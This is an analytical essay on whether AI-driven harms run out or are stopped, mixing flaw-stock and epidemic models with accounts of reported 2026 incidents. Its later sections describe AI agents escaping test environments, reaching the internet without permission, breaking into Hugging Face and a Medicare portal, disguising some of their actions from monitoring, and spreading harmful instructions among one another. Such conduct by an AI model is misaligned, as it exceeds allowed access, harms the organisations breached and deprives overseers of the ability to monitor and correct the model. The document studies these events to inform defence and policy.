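### The stock of unfixed flaws

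Suppose, as an illustration, that a company fixes 10 per cent of the flaws in its program each month, counting those that nobody knew about when the month began. New code adds 20 flaws a month. If F is the number of flaws, r the share that the company fixes each month and b the number that new code adds, then

$$F_{t+1}=(1-r)F_t+b,\qquad F^*=\frac{b}{r}.$$

If a company's software gains 20 new flaws a month and the company repairs 10 per cent of existing flaws each month, the number of flaws settles at 20/0.1, or 200, whether it starts at 1,000 or at zero. If AI-written code raises the number of new flaws to 60 a month, the total settles at 600. Using AI to find and repair 30 per cent of flaws a month would bring it back to 200, and even repairing 90 per cent would leave 67. New flaws keep the total from reaching zero, just as births keep adding people who can catch measles. The company could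 eliminate its flaws only if new ones stopped arriving, and at a repair rate of 10 per cent a month it would then need about five and a half years to get from 1,000 flaws to one.

Reducing the number of flaws doesn't reduce the risk to users proportionally. If attackers have a 1 per cent chance of finding each flaw in a given month, their chance of finding at least one of F flaws is 1 − 0.99^F.

| New flaws a month | Share fixed each month | Stock | Chance that attackers find at least one |
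|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10% | 600 | 99.8% |
| 20 | 10% | 200 | 87% |
| 20 | 50% | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 4 | 4% |

Cutting the stock of flaws from 600 to 200 hardly affects the attackers, but cutting it from 200 to 40 affects them a great deal.

### The dispute over exhausting flaws

The security specialist Dan Geer made this point in his 2014 speech *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik* by asking whether flaws are sparse or dense. Each repair noticeably reduces what is left for attackers if flaws are sparse, but achieves almost nothing if they are dense. Geer proposed that the US government outbid everyone else for newly found flaws and publish them all, which makes sense only if flaws are sparse.

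Ten years earlier, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla (2004) had looked for signs that the pool was shrinking. If it was, people should have found fewer flaws in a given program as the years passed, but he could not rule out that the rate was constant. He also argued that when a well-meaning researcher finds a flaw and keeps quiet, there is no reason to expect a break-in unless someone else finds it too. He accepted that how often this happened was an open question.

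Ozment (2005) tested several statistical models on flaws found in OpenBSD, a free operating system. Two fitted acceptably, and both implied that the pool of undiscovered flaws was shrinking, though he warned that other models might fit without implying this. His data also contradicted the claim that two people were unlikely to find the same flaw.

*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006), a longer study of OpenBSD, covered 7.5 years and 15 versions. Of the reported flaws, 62 per cent had been in the code from the start, and reports of these old flaws became less frequent. The decline was slow, because half of the old flaws lasted at least 2.6 years, which corresponds to a repair rate of at most about 2 per cent a month. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) later extended the comparison to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of the web browser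 Firefox. Both became less vulnerable, although newer code was not necessarily safer than older code.

Finding the same flaw twice also helps to estimate how many exist. Suppose two teams search a program independently and find 40 and 50 flaws, of which 20 are the same. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all flaws, which puts the total near 100. In general, if the teams find n₁ and n₂ flaws and m of them match, the estimate is

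$$N\approx\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

With only one match, the estimate would be 2,000. A reader commenting on Schneier (2015), *How Many Vulnerabilities Are there in Software?*, pointed out that even a small pool of flaws helps little if attackers search differently from defenders. Defenders could then fix most of the flaws without fixing the ones that attackers use.

### What AI tools found in 2026

Firefox had been getting safer by the older measure before Mozilla got a much better way to find its security flaws. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 flaws a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic had given to only a few organisations, found 271 of the 423. Mozilla rated 180 of those 271 as high severity. The flaws it described from this work included one that was 15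 years old and another that was 20.

The earlier decline therefore partly reflected what people could find with the tools they had. People find the easiest flaws first, so discovery slows while many others remain for a better tool to expose. Similarly, an outbreak that reaches the most sociable people first slows while many others remain uninfected.

Mozilla's experience also somewhat supports the idea that flaws can run out. In The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*, Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, called flaws "finite" and said defenders could "finally find them all". He had seen none that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and SecurityWeek reported that he doesn't expect future models to discover entirely new kinds. Some repairs also remove a whole class of flaws. After several researchers escaped Firefox's protections by altering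 certain shared objects in its code, engineers made those objects unchangeable by default. The AI tools later tried the same route many times and failed.

Mozilla plans to check new code as programmers add it, which would reduce b as well as raise r. But in May 2026 it said it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden flaws, and one month of record repairs can't show how many remain.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the free data-transfer tool curl, proposed a test in *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026). If tools can find nearly every flaw, they should soon be finding only recent ones, and the age of newly reported flaws should fall towards zero. In the simple model, where every flaw has the same chance r of being repaired each month, the average age at repair is about 1/r months, which is ten months when r is 10 per cent and two when r is 50 per cent.

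In April 2026 neither the age of curl's flaws nor the number of repairs had started to fall, and Stenberg concluded, "We are not close". He acknowledged that one project is weak evidence. The test also lags, because a better tool finds old flaws first. He added that repairs can introduce mistakes. If every ten repairs in the illustrative program added one new flaw, its stock of flaws would settle at 222 instead of 200.

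The months since then have not brought a clear decline. Curl's release notes imply 8 security fixes in April, 18 in June and 9 in early September, and *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) schedules 22 more for 14 October. The low September figure came after the maintainers accepted no reports in July. Other searches kept finding flaws in curl after Mythos Preview had found only one and a security company had told SecurityWeek that the easy ones were "long gone". One tool finding few flaws is therefore poor evidence that few remain.

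People now also report the same flaw several days in a row, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*. But people who use the same AI model aren't searching independently and may all miss the same flaws, so these matches are weaker evidence of a small pool of flaws than the two teams' arithmetic would suggest. The duplicates still weaken Rescorla's case for leaving flaws alone, since an attacker with the same model could probably find the same ones.

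### From finding a flaw to installing the repair

Finding flaws faster doesn't help much if nobody has time to fix them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that checking, reporting and repairing them had become the bottleneck. By 22 May, Anthropic had told 281 open-source projects about 1,596 flaws, according to its dashboard, as quoted by Openwall (2026). It knew of repairs for 97, or 6 per cent. Longform.social quoted the company as saying that it knew of repairs for 75 of the 530 more serious flaws, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

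Maintainers may have received many of the reports only recently, so those percentages are not repair rates. The underlying numbers are also disputed. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found something "fishy" about the data and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, said after five months that the published figures didn't reconcile, though it agreed that AI is valuable for finding flaws.

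Curl's maintainers have independently described the same bottleneck. In May they were receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quoted. About one report in six identified a real vulnerability, but somebody had to read them all. This left less time for new features, so fewer new flaws may have been introduced.

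If people have limited time for repairs, the stock of unrepaired flaws may never level off. Suppose the example company can repair at most 50 flaws a month, however many it finds. If new code adds 60 a month, the stock grows by 10 every month.

A published repair then has to reach users. For one curl flaw, Debian's *CVE-2026-18924* listed a repair in versions of the operating system still in preparation, but not in two already in use. Stenberg also described a large American power company that asked for help with an outdated copy of curl's code on a Windows computer. Another application had installed the copy, and only that application's maker could safely replace it.

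If a million computers have a flaw and a fifth of those still vulnerable install the repair each month, about 69,000 remain vulnerable after a year. In the meantime, attackers can study the repair to learn what it fixed. This is why Mozilla usually keeps detailed reports private for several months after publishing a repair.

### How earlier worms stopped, and why Conficker didn't

Some worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, stopped spreading because of how they were written. Code Red infected about 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours in July 2001, stopped spreading on the 20th as programmed, and started again on 1 August. In May 2017 a researcher halted most of WannaCry's spread by registering a web address that the worm checked before it ran. The computers it had not reached were still vulnerable unless their owners had fixed the flaw it used, and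 the following month another program, NotPetya, spread partly through the same flaw.

Repairs last longer. *Know Your Enemy* (Leder and Werner, 2009) describes 2003 and 2004 as the big years for worms that spread across the internet, with Blaster and Sasser, and notes that about four years passed before a similar one appeared. One likely reason is that Microsoft turned on a firewall by default in Windows XP from August 2004, which blocked many of the connections such worms needed. Another worm, Welchia, removed Blaster and installed Microsoft's repair, but it overloaded networks in the process.

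The Conficker worm ended the quiet period when it appeared in late 2008, about a month after Microsoft had published a fix. Defenders took control of the web addresses from which Conficker fetched its instructions, and its makers abandoned it. Six years later, nearly a million computers were still infected, according to *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015), which counted the machines that still contacted those addresses.

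Several countries, including Germany and Australia, had national programmes to help owners clean their computers, but Asghari and colleagues found no evidence that these sped up the removal of Conficker. Differences between countries had more to do with how developed their computing was and how much unlicensed software people used, according to passages from the paper quoted in The Register (2015). Softpedia reported that removal was even slower than the replacement of computers running Windows XP.

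A group of neglected computers was enough for Conficker to persist without an adaptive attacker, new flaws or skilled operators. Other programs infected some of these computers too. CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete* reports that up to a tenth of the machines infected with GameOver Zeus, a later program that criminals used to steal money, also had Conficker. A high average repair rate can hide such a group, just as national vaccination figures can hide a town where few children are vaccinated.

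### Harmful instructions among AI agents

AI agents that exchange messages can pass on harmful instructions. Researchers have modelled this spread with equations like those for disease, but in their models an agent that recovers can be infected by the same instructions again. Recovery clears the instructions from what the agent is working with and leaves the underlying AI model unchanged.

In the model of Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, agents talk in random pairs, and in each pair one asks and the other answers. An infected agent that asks has a chance β of infecting a healthy agent that answers, and every infected agent has a chance γ of recovering in each round. If c is the infected share,

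$$\frac{dc}{dt}=\frac{\beta c(1-c)}{2}-\gamma c.$$

The infection dies out if β is no more than 2γ. Otherwise the infected share settles at 1 − 2γ/β, which is two-thirds when β is 0.6 and γ is 0.1. Raising γ to 0.3 ends the outbreak. *AgentWorm* (2026) uses the same kind of model without the pairing. Its infected share settles at 1 − γ/β, where β and γ are now the rates of infection and recovery, so the infection dies out if agents recover at least as fast as they infect others.

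Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, express the condition as a reproduction number. When all agents are alike,

$$R_0=dq,$$

where d is the average number of agents that an affected agent contacts before it recovers or somebody isolates it, and q is the chance that each of them adopts the harmful behaviour. With eight contacts and a 10 per cent chance, R0 is 0.8 and the outbreak dies out. At 15 per cent, R0 is 1.2 and it can keep growing.

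These outbreaks end if agents make fewer contacts, resist more often or recover faster, not because past infection has left too few vulnerable agents. A company could, however, protect thousands of agents at once by updating the model they share, which would be far faster than any vaccination campaign. But because they share a model, one weakness may expose them all.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet measured the rates of contact and recovery needed to tell whether real groups of agents are above or below the threshold. The closest real case is from July 2026, when OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board while breaking into the AI company Hugging Face. An independent investigation that Wu and colleagues cite counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and about 700 in the attack. It is unclear how the agents came to gather there. One may have led another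 to the board, but they may also have had the same information or discovered it separately, which would not be contagion.

### AI systems that copy themselves

An AI system that could copy itself onto new computers would be a computer worm able to change its methods. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, breaks this ability into smaller tasks, such as obtaining computing power. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that success on these tests rose from about 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. The institute considered the models unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, and none had tried to copy itself unprompted. Its earlier *RepliBench* (2025) found that models could rent computers from cloud companies but struggled to pass identity checks and keep copies running reliably.

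According to The Next Web, the institute has since confirmed that Mythos Preview can carry out multi-stage network attacks by itself. Breaking into a network is one step towards self-replication, but the system would also have to move a working copy of itself there and keep it running.

The supply of targets may be the tightest limit for now. The Conficker worm could run on an ordinary office computer, but the most capable AI models need expensive chips, whose owners are more likely to notice if someone else uses them. The supply would grow if smaller models became capable enough, or if a copy of a model could rent computers with stolen money.

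### Harms with no comparable pool

A programmer can fix a software flaw once and copy the fix to every user, but nobody can do this for people's judgement. Someone who has lost money to a fake investment scheme may recognise the next one, yet still believe a caller who offers to recover the money. The US Federal Trade Commission warns that criminals who run this fraud seek out people who have already lost money, so being deceived once can increase the risk of being targeted again.

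Even when people do learn, the protection can fade. Suppose, as an illustration, that each month a share a of a company's unwary staff learn to spot fake invoices, while a share w of the wary staff forget, leave and are replaced by new recruits, or meet a trick they don't know. The unwary share settles at

$$\frac{w}{a+w}.$$

If 20 per cent of unwary staff become wary in each period and 5 per cent of wary staff become unwary again, the unwary share settles at a fifth. If AI helps criminals change their tricks fast enough to double the second rate, it settles at a third. A rule that accountants must confirm every new bank account by telephone could protect a company better than training, because it doesn't rely on them spotting the fake.

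Harm to courts, elections and public trust is even harder to measure, because nobody can list the weaknesses of a public debate or say what share of them people fixed in a given month.

In a bank run, the targets are the deposits, and they run out only when the bank has paid out everything it can. Translators may likewise run out of work to lose to AI, but that would not protect their income or the workers in the next occupation AI affects.

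## Whether alarm, shutdown or a public backstop would stop AI-driven harms

Even if targets don't run out, an AI-driven harm can end because people avoid it or somebody stops its source. Where fear causes much of the damage, a public promise to pay might also end it. In 2026 AI agents broke into several organisations' computers, and these incidents are the best evidence so far on whether avoidance or stopping the source works.

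### Whether victims notice the harm

People stayed at home in 2020 partly because they knew that others were dying, but an organisation may not know that an AI agent has copied its files.

In June 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had an agent research public medical spending. The agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and retrieved non-public files. The Australian government did not notice the breach. The portal held national totals rather than patients' histories, according to *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026).

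OpenAI found the intrusion nearly two months later, while reviewing billions of past agent runs. It then took another month to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The warning went to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff saw it the next afternoon. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from documents a minister released to parliament.

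Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July, discovered its own intrusion within days.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| Victim learns of it | By 16 July, from its own checks | 11 September, from OpenAI |
| OpenAI links it to its agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| Public learns of it | 16 July | 24 September |

Even a victim that notices an attack quickly may struggle to trace the cause. Hugging Face and OpenAI took until 20 July to work out that they were investigating the same attack.

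Avoiding the harm is difficult too. The Medicare portal had access controls, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent found a way around them. Services Australia could repair the flaw after learning of it, but an agency can't protect a public statistics service by keeping it offline.

Hidden harm weakens any response that depends on people seeing danger. Suppose companies follow Atkeson's rule and take more care as they hear of more intrusions, but hear of only a share p of them. If d is the number of intrusions a day, growth stops at

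$$d=\frac{\ln(R_0 s)}{kp}.$$

With an R0 of 3, a k of 0.01 and nearly every company vulnerable, intrusions level off at about 110 a day if companies hear of them all, and at about 550 if they hear of only a fifth. This illustration applies only to attacks that spread between companies, but caution has the same weakness against a single attacker who chooses victims one by one.

Investigating one incident can uncover others, much as tracing a patient's contacts can reveal unreported infections. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began searching about 50 petabytes of data for similar activity, and by October it had notified more than 100 organisations, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. That figure comes from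 unnamed sources, and many of the incidents may have been harmless.

This kind of search requires an operator that keeps records and is willing to report what it finds. Criminals have no reason to do either. In September, Spain's data protection agency was investigating a breach in which an AI agent had allegedly logged in to a system, found a flaw and reached personal data (Townsend, 2026, *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*). If criminals ran that agent, the victim could not expect them to disclose what it had done.

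So far, alarm has probably done more to change what governments and AI companies do than to help victims avoid attacks. Australia set up a taskforce after the Medicare breach, and the breach strengthened its government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

### How the Hugging Face attack ended

The July attack happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated testing environment to contain them. The agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face while trying to do well on the test. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and never planned to release.

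OpenAI's August technical report describes several earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May an internal team saw some of them exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a test, but the on-call team advised them that they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken control of a service in the research environment. The responders took the service offline and made repairs, and testing resumed on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face began four days later.

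OpenAI accepts that some of these signs could have prompted an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. On either account, the monitoring tools worked better than the decisions that followed, since staff had enough information to stop the test on 27 June.

The attack then faded before OpenAI knew about it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with the research group Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), messages between the agents peaked on 11 July and fell sharply towards the end of 13 July. Many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why. Hugging Face's response may have contributed to the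 decline, but OpenAI's can't have, because OpenAI did not suspect its agents of the attack until 20 July.

The danger remained after those runs ended. On 19 July, agents using a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the same service. Similarly, a smallpox patient's bedding could infect someone after the patient had gone.

Another alert that day finally led to a full shutdown. OpenAI stopped the tests, cut off network access and deleted accounts the agents had created. By 23 July it had shut down the research model's whole family and locked away their weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main research model and models derived from it. Four days later it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

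### What having one operator made possible

OpenAI could act within days because it controlled the agents, the computers they ran on and the model's weights. It also had records of what the agents had done, needed no court order, and had no customers relying on the research model. This was close to the easiest case for a shutdown, yet the company still took more than a week after the attack to realise that its agents were responsible.

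Shutting down a popular commercial model would cost much more. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, took part in the attack with reduced safeguards. OpenAI kept the commercial version available, arguing that the protections around it would have detected such behaviour.

With many operators, even near-perfect cooperation can fail. Suppose 1,000 companies run copies of a harmful program, and each has a 99 per cent chance of shutting its copy down. On average ten copies survive, and the chance that none does is

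$$0.99^{1000}\approx 0.00004,$$

or about 1 in 23,000. If the program can spread again, one surviving copy may be enough.

AI-driven harms are harder to stop when a model's weights have been published, because anyone can download them, run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards. The developer can withdraw the file from its website but can't recall the copies. It also has no records of what the model does elsewhere, so it could not search them for victims as OpenAI did. Cloud companies could refuse to run a dangerous model, which would restrict people without expensive chips of their own, but this would be slower and less complete than one company switching off its own machines.

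Even a single operator can't trace its agents' actions without reliable records. METR found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though all the cases were small. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning that might be the last. A smaller warning came within weeks, when OpenAI caught a research model that had gained internet access. Catching that model doesn't show that agents will keep leaving clear evidence as they become more capable.

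### What the training pauses achieved

OpenAI announced in August that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for completing tasks) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer, but OpenAI said that some research continued.

The second pause followed the escape in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained it and stopped training its most capable models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. In that time, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its strengthened environments. Some reached the internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they had used, then resumed training on 1 October.

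These pauses show that a company can voluntarily stop a source of harm, even while competing with others. Their effect on later harm is less clear. The Medicare intrusion came to light after the first pause but happened before it, so it isn't evidence that the pause failed. The September escape is better evidence of failure, because it happened after OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its controls.

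After a pause, as after a lockdown, the danger returns unless something else has changed. The repairs in September were a lasting change, but they may not have been enough. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported several more weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting the safeguards on its released products. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the two groups had not verified these fixes.

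Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI expects to need more pauses. This suggests that the pauses repeatedly control a continuing danger rather than eliminate it.

One company's pause also leaves its rivals free to continue. Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed intrusions by their own models, which they blamed on tests mistakenly left connected to the internet. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026) reports that an outside testing firm made the mistake in Meta's case. So even before a model's release, more than one organisation may have to act to stop it. A government could require every company to pause, but President Donald Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

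### Why money can't undo an intrusion

A central bank can stop some panics by creating the cash that depositors want, but no public body can undo an intrusion or make leaked information secret again.

Some stolen information can be replaced. Hugging Face changed login details that the agents had obtained, which made the old ones useless. The agents had also downloaded four private collections of its program code. If a criminal had taken that code, Hugging Face could have rewritten parts of it, but the criminal would still have known how the old version worked. The loss can be worse for a hospital patient whose records are stolen, because her medical history can't be replaced.

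Money can still limit the damage after an attack. A company that can pay for engineers and wages while its systems are down is less likely to fail and leave its suppliers unpaid. A public backstop could therefore stop an attack from causing a wave of bankruptcies, though the attacker could strike again. But if a public fund reimburses victims for ransoms, more of them may pay, which would make blackmail more profitable and could encourage attackers.

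### The state as insurer of last resort

Several proposals would make the state responsible for losses too large for private insurers. Insurance works best when a company covers many customers whose losses are unrelated, such as house fires in different cities. Losses from AI may be related, since one flaw in a widely used model could harm thousands of customers on the same day. Jackson thinks incidents costing millions to billions of dollars are plausible, and argues that preparing for them matters more if they can spread.

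The United States already has a programme of this kind for terrorism. Many insurers stopped covering attacks after September 2001, and in 2002 Congress promised that the government would share very large losses. Insurers began offering cover again, and the programme paid no claims for two decades. Like the 2008 guarantee for money market funds, the promise calmed the firms it protected, but it did nothing to stop terrorists.

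In 2024 the researcher Cristian Trout proposed a public backstop for AI meant to make harm less likely as well as pay for it. Developers would have to buy protection from the government, which would charge more for riskier work. The fees would help fund safety research.

An example shows why the fee could matter. Suppose a developer worth $2 billion has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the developer can lose only its $2 billion, so its own expected loss is $20 million a year. Suppose also that a safety measure costing $30 million a year would halve the risk. It would prevent $50 million of expected damage a year but save the developer only $10 million, so the developer has no financial reason to adopt it.

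Now let the government cover everything the developer can't pay and charge a fair price for it. If q is the chance of the disaster, L the damage and W what the developer can pay, the annual fee is

$$q(L-W).$$

The fee falls from $80 million to $40 million if the developer adopts the measure. The developer also saves $10 million from its own lower risk, so it saves $50 million in total by spending $30 million. Under a flat fee, it would save only the $10 million and have no financial reason to adopt the measure. Free protection would leave taxpayers with most of the loss.

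Estimating q is difficult because nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to count, as fire insurers have of past fires. Trout would survey experts, including the developers, and reward honest answers. If the experts wrongly put the risk at 0.1 per cent, the measure would reduce the fee by only $4 million, and the developer would again have no reason to pay for the measure. The government also has to be able to afford its promise, which Ireland's government could not in 2010.

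Even a well-priced scheme can prevent harm only before an incident. Once an attack is under way, a payment can help the victims recover, but someone still has to stop the attacker.

### Bank runs that AI starts or speeds up

The old remedies suit AI-triggered bank runs much better, because depositors want cash. In 2025 the British research group Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper tested whether AI could help to start a run. They used AI to create false claims that customers' money was unsafe, then showed these claims to British bank customers. About a third said they would be extremely likely to move their money, and another 27 per cent somewhat likely. The researchers estimated that £10 of social media advertising could move up to £1 million in deposits.

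That estimate is probably far too high. People can tell a researcher they would move their savings without having to do it, and real customers would also hear the bank's denial. £10 of advertising would have to persuade 200 people if each moved £5,000. The study is better evidence that AI makes convincing rumours cheap than that such rumours would bring down a bank.

AI could also speed up the withdrawals. The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue that it could shorten a crisis from days or weeks to minutes or hours. Their reasoning follows Diamond and Dybvig's model, except that programs manage the money of many investors and could all withdraw it at nearly the same moment. This is an argument about incentives, and nobody has yet observed a bank run of this kind.

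One experiment gives some reason to doubt that AI traders would copy one another in a panic. In 2025 the Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee had language models play a trading game that other researchers had used with finance professionals. The models relied more on their own information than the professionals had, and copied other traders less, though instructions that stressed making a profit could lead them to follow the crowd. Programs can also act alike without copying one another if they share a model and read the same news. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms relying on similar models could react to stress in similar ways.

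The speed of a run determines whether help can arrive in time. Suppose total withdrawals start at x₀ and double every T hours. A bank with cash C runs out after

$$t=T\log_2\!\left(\frac{C}{x_0}\right).$$

The illustrative bank from the earlier sections has cash of 10. If the first withdrawals amount to 0.1, it can last for 6.6 doublings.

| Withdrawals double every | Cash of 10 lasts | Cash of 20 lasts |
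|---|---|---|
| Day | 6.6 days | 7.6 days |
| Hour | 6.6 hours | 7.6 hours |
| 5 minutes | 33 minutes | 38 minutes |

When withdrawals from a bank keep doubling, holding twice as much cash keeps it open for only one more doubling. If withdrawals double every day, officials have time to examine the bank's loans and arrange emergency lending. If withdrawals double every five minutes, the bank could run out of cash before the officials have met.

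Deposit insurance avoids this problem because it is in place before the run begins. Software could strengthen it by dividing large savings among several banks to keep each deposit below the insured limit. Big companies would still hold uninsured money, as most of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors did in 2023. Banks could also delay unusually large withdrawals for a few hours to give themselves time to expose a fake video. But an employer might then miss payday, as some did during the suspensions of 1893 and 1907.

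Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that central banks prepare loans that start automatically when a crisis meets conditions set in advance. Banks can already pledge assets to a central bank ahead of time, so the central bank doesn't have to value them during a run. An automatic lender would be fast enough to save a sound bank from a false rumour. But it would lend before anyone had checked whether the rumour was true, so it would need to value the assets cautiously. If it valued them too cautiously, it would lend a sound bank too little to survive.
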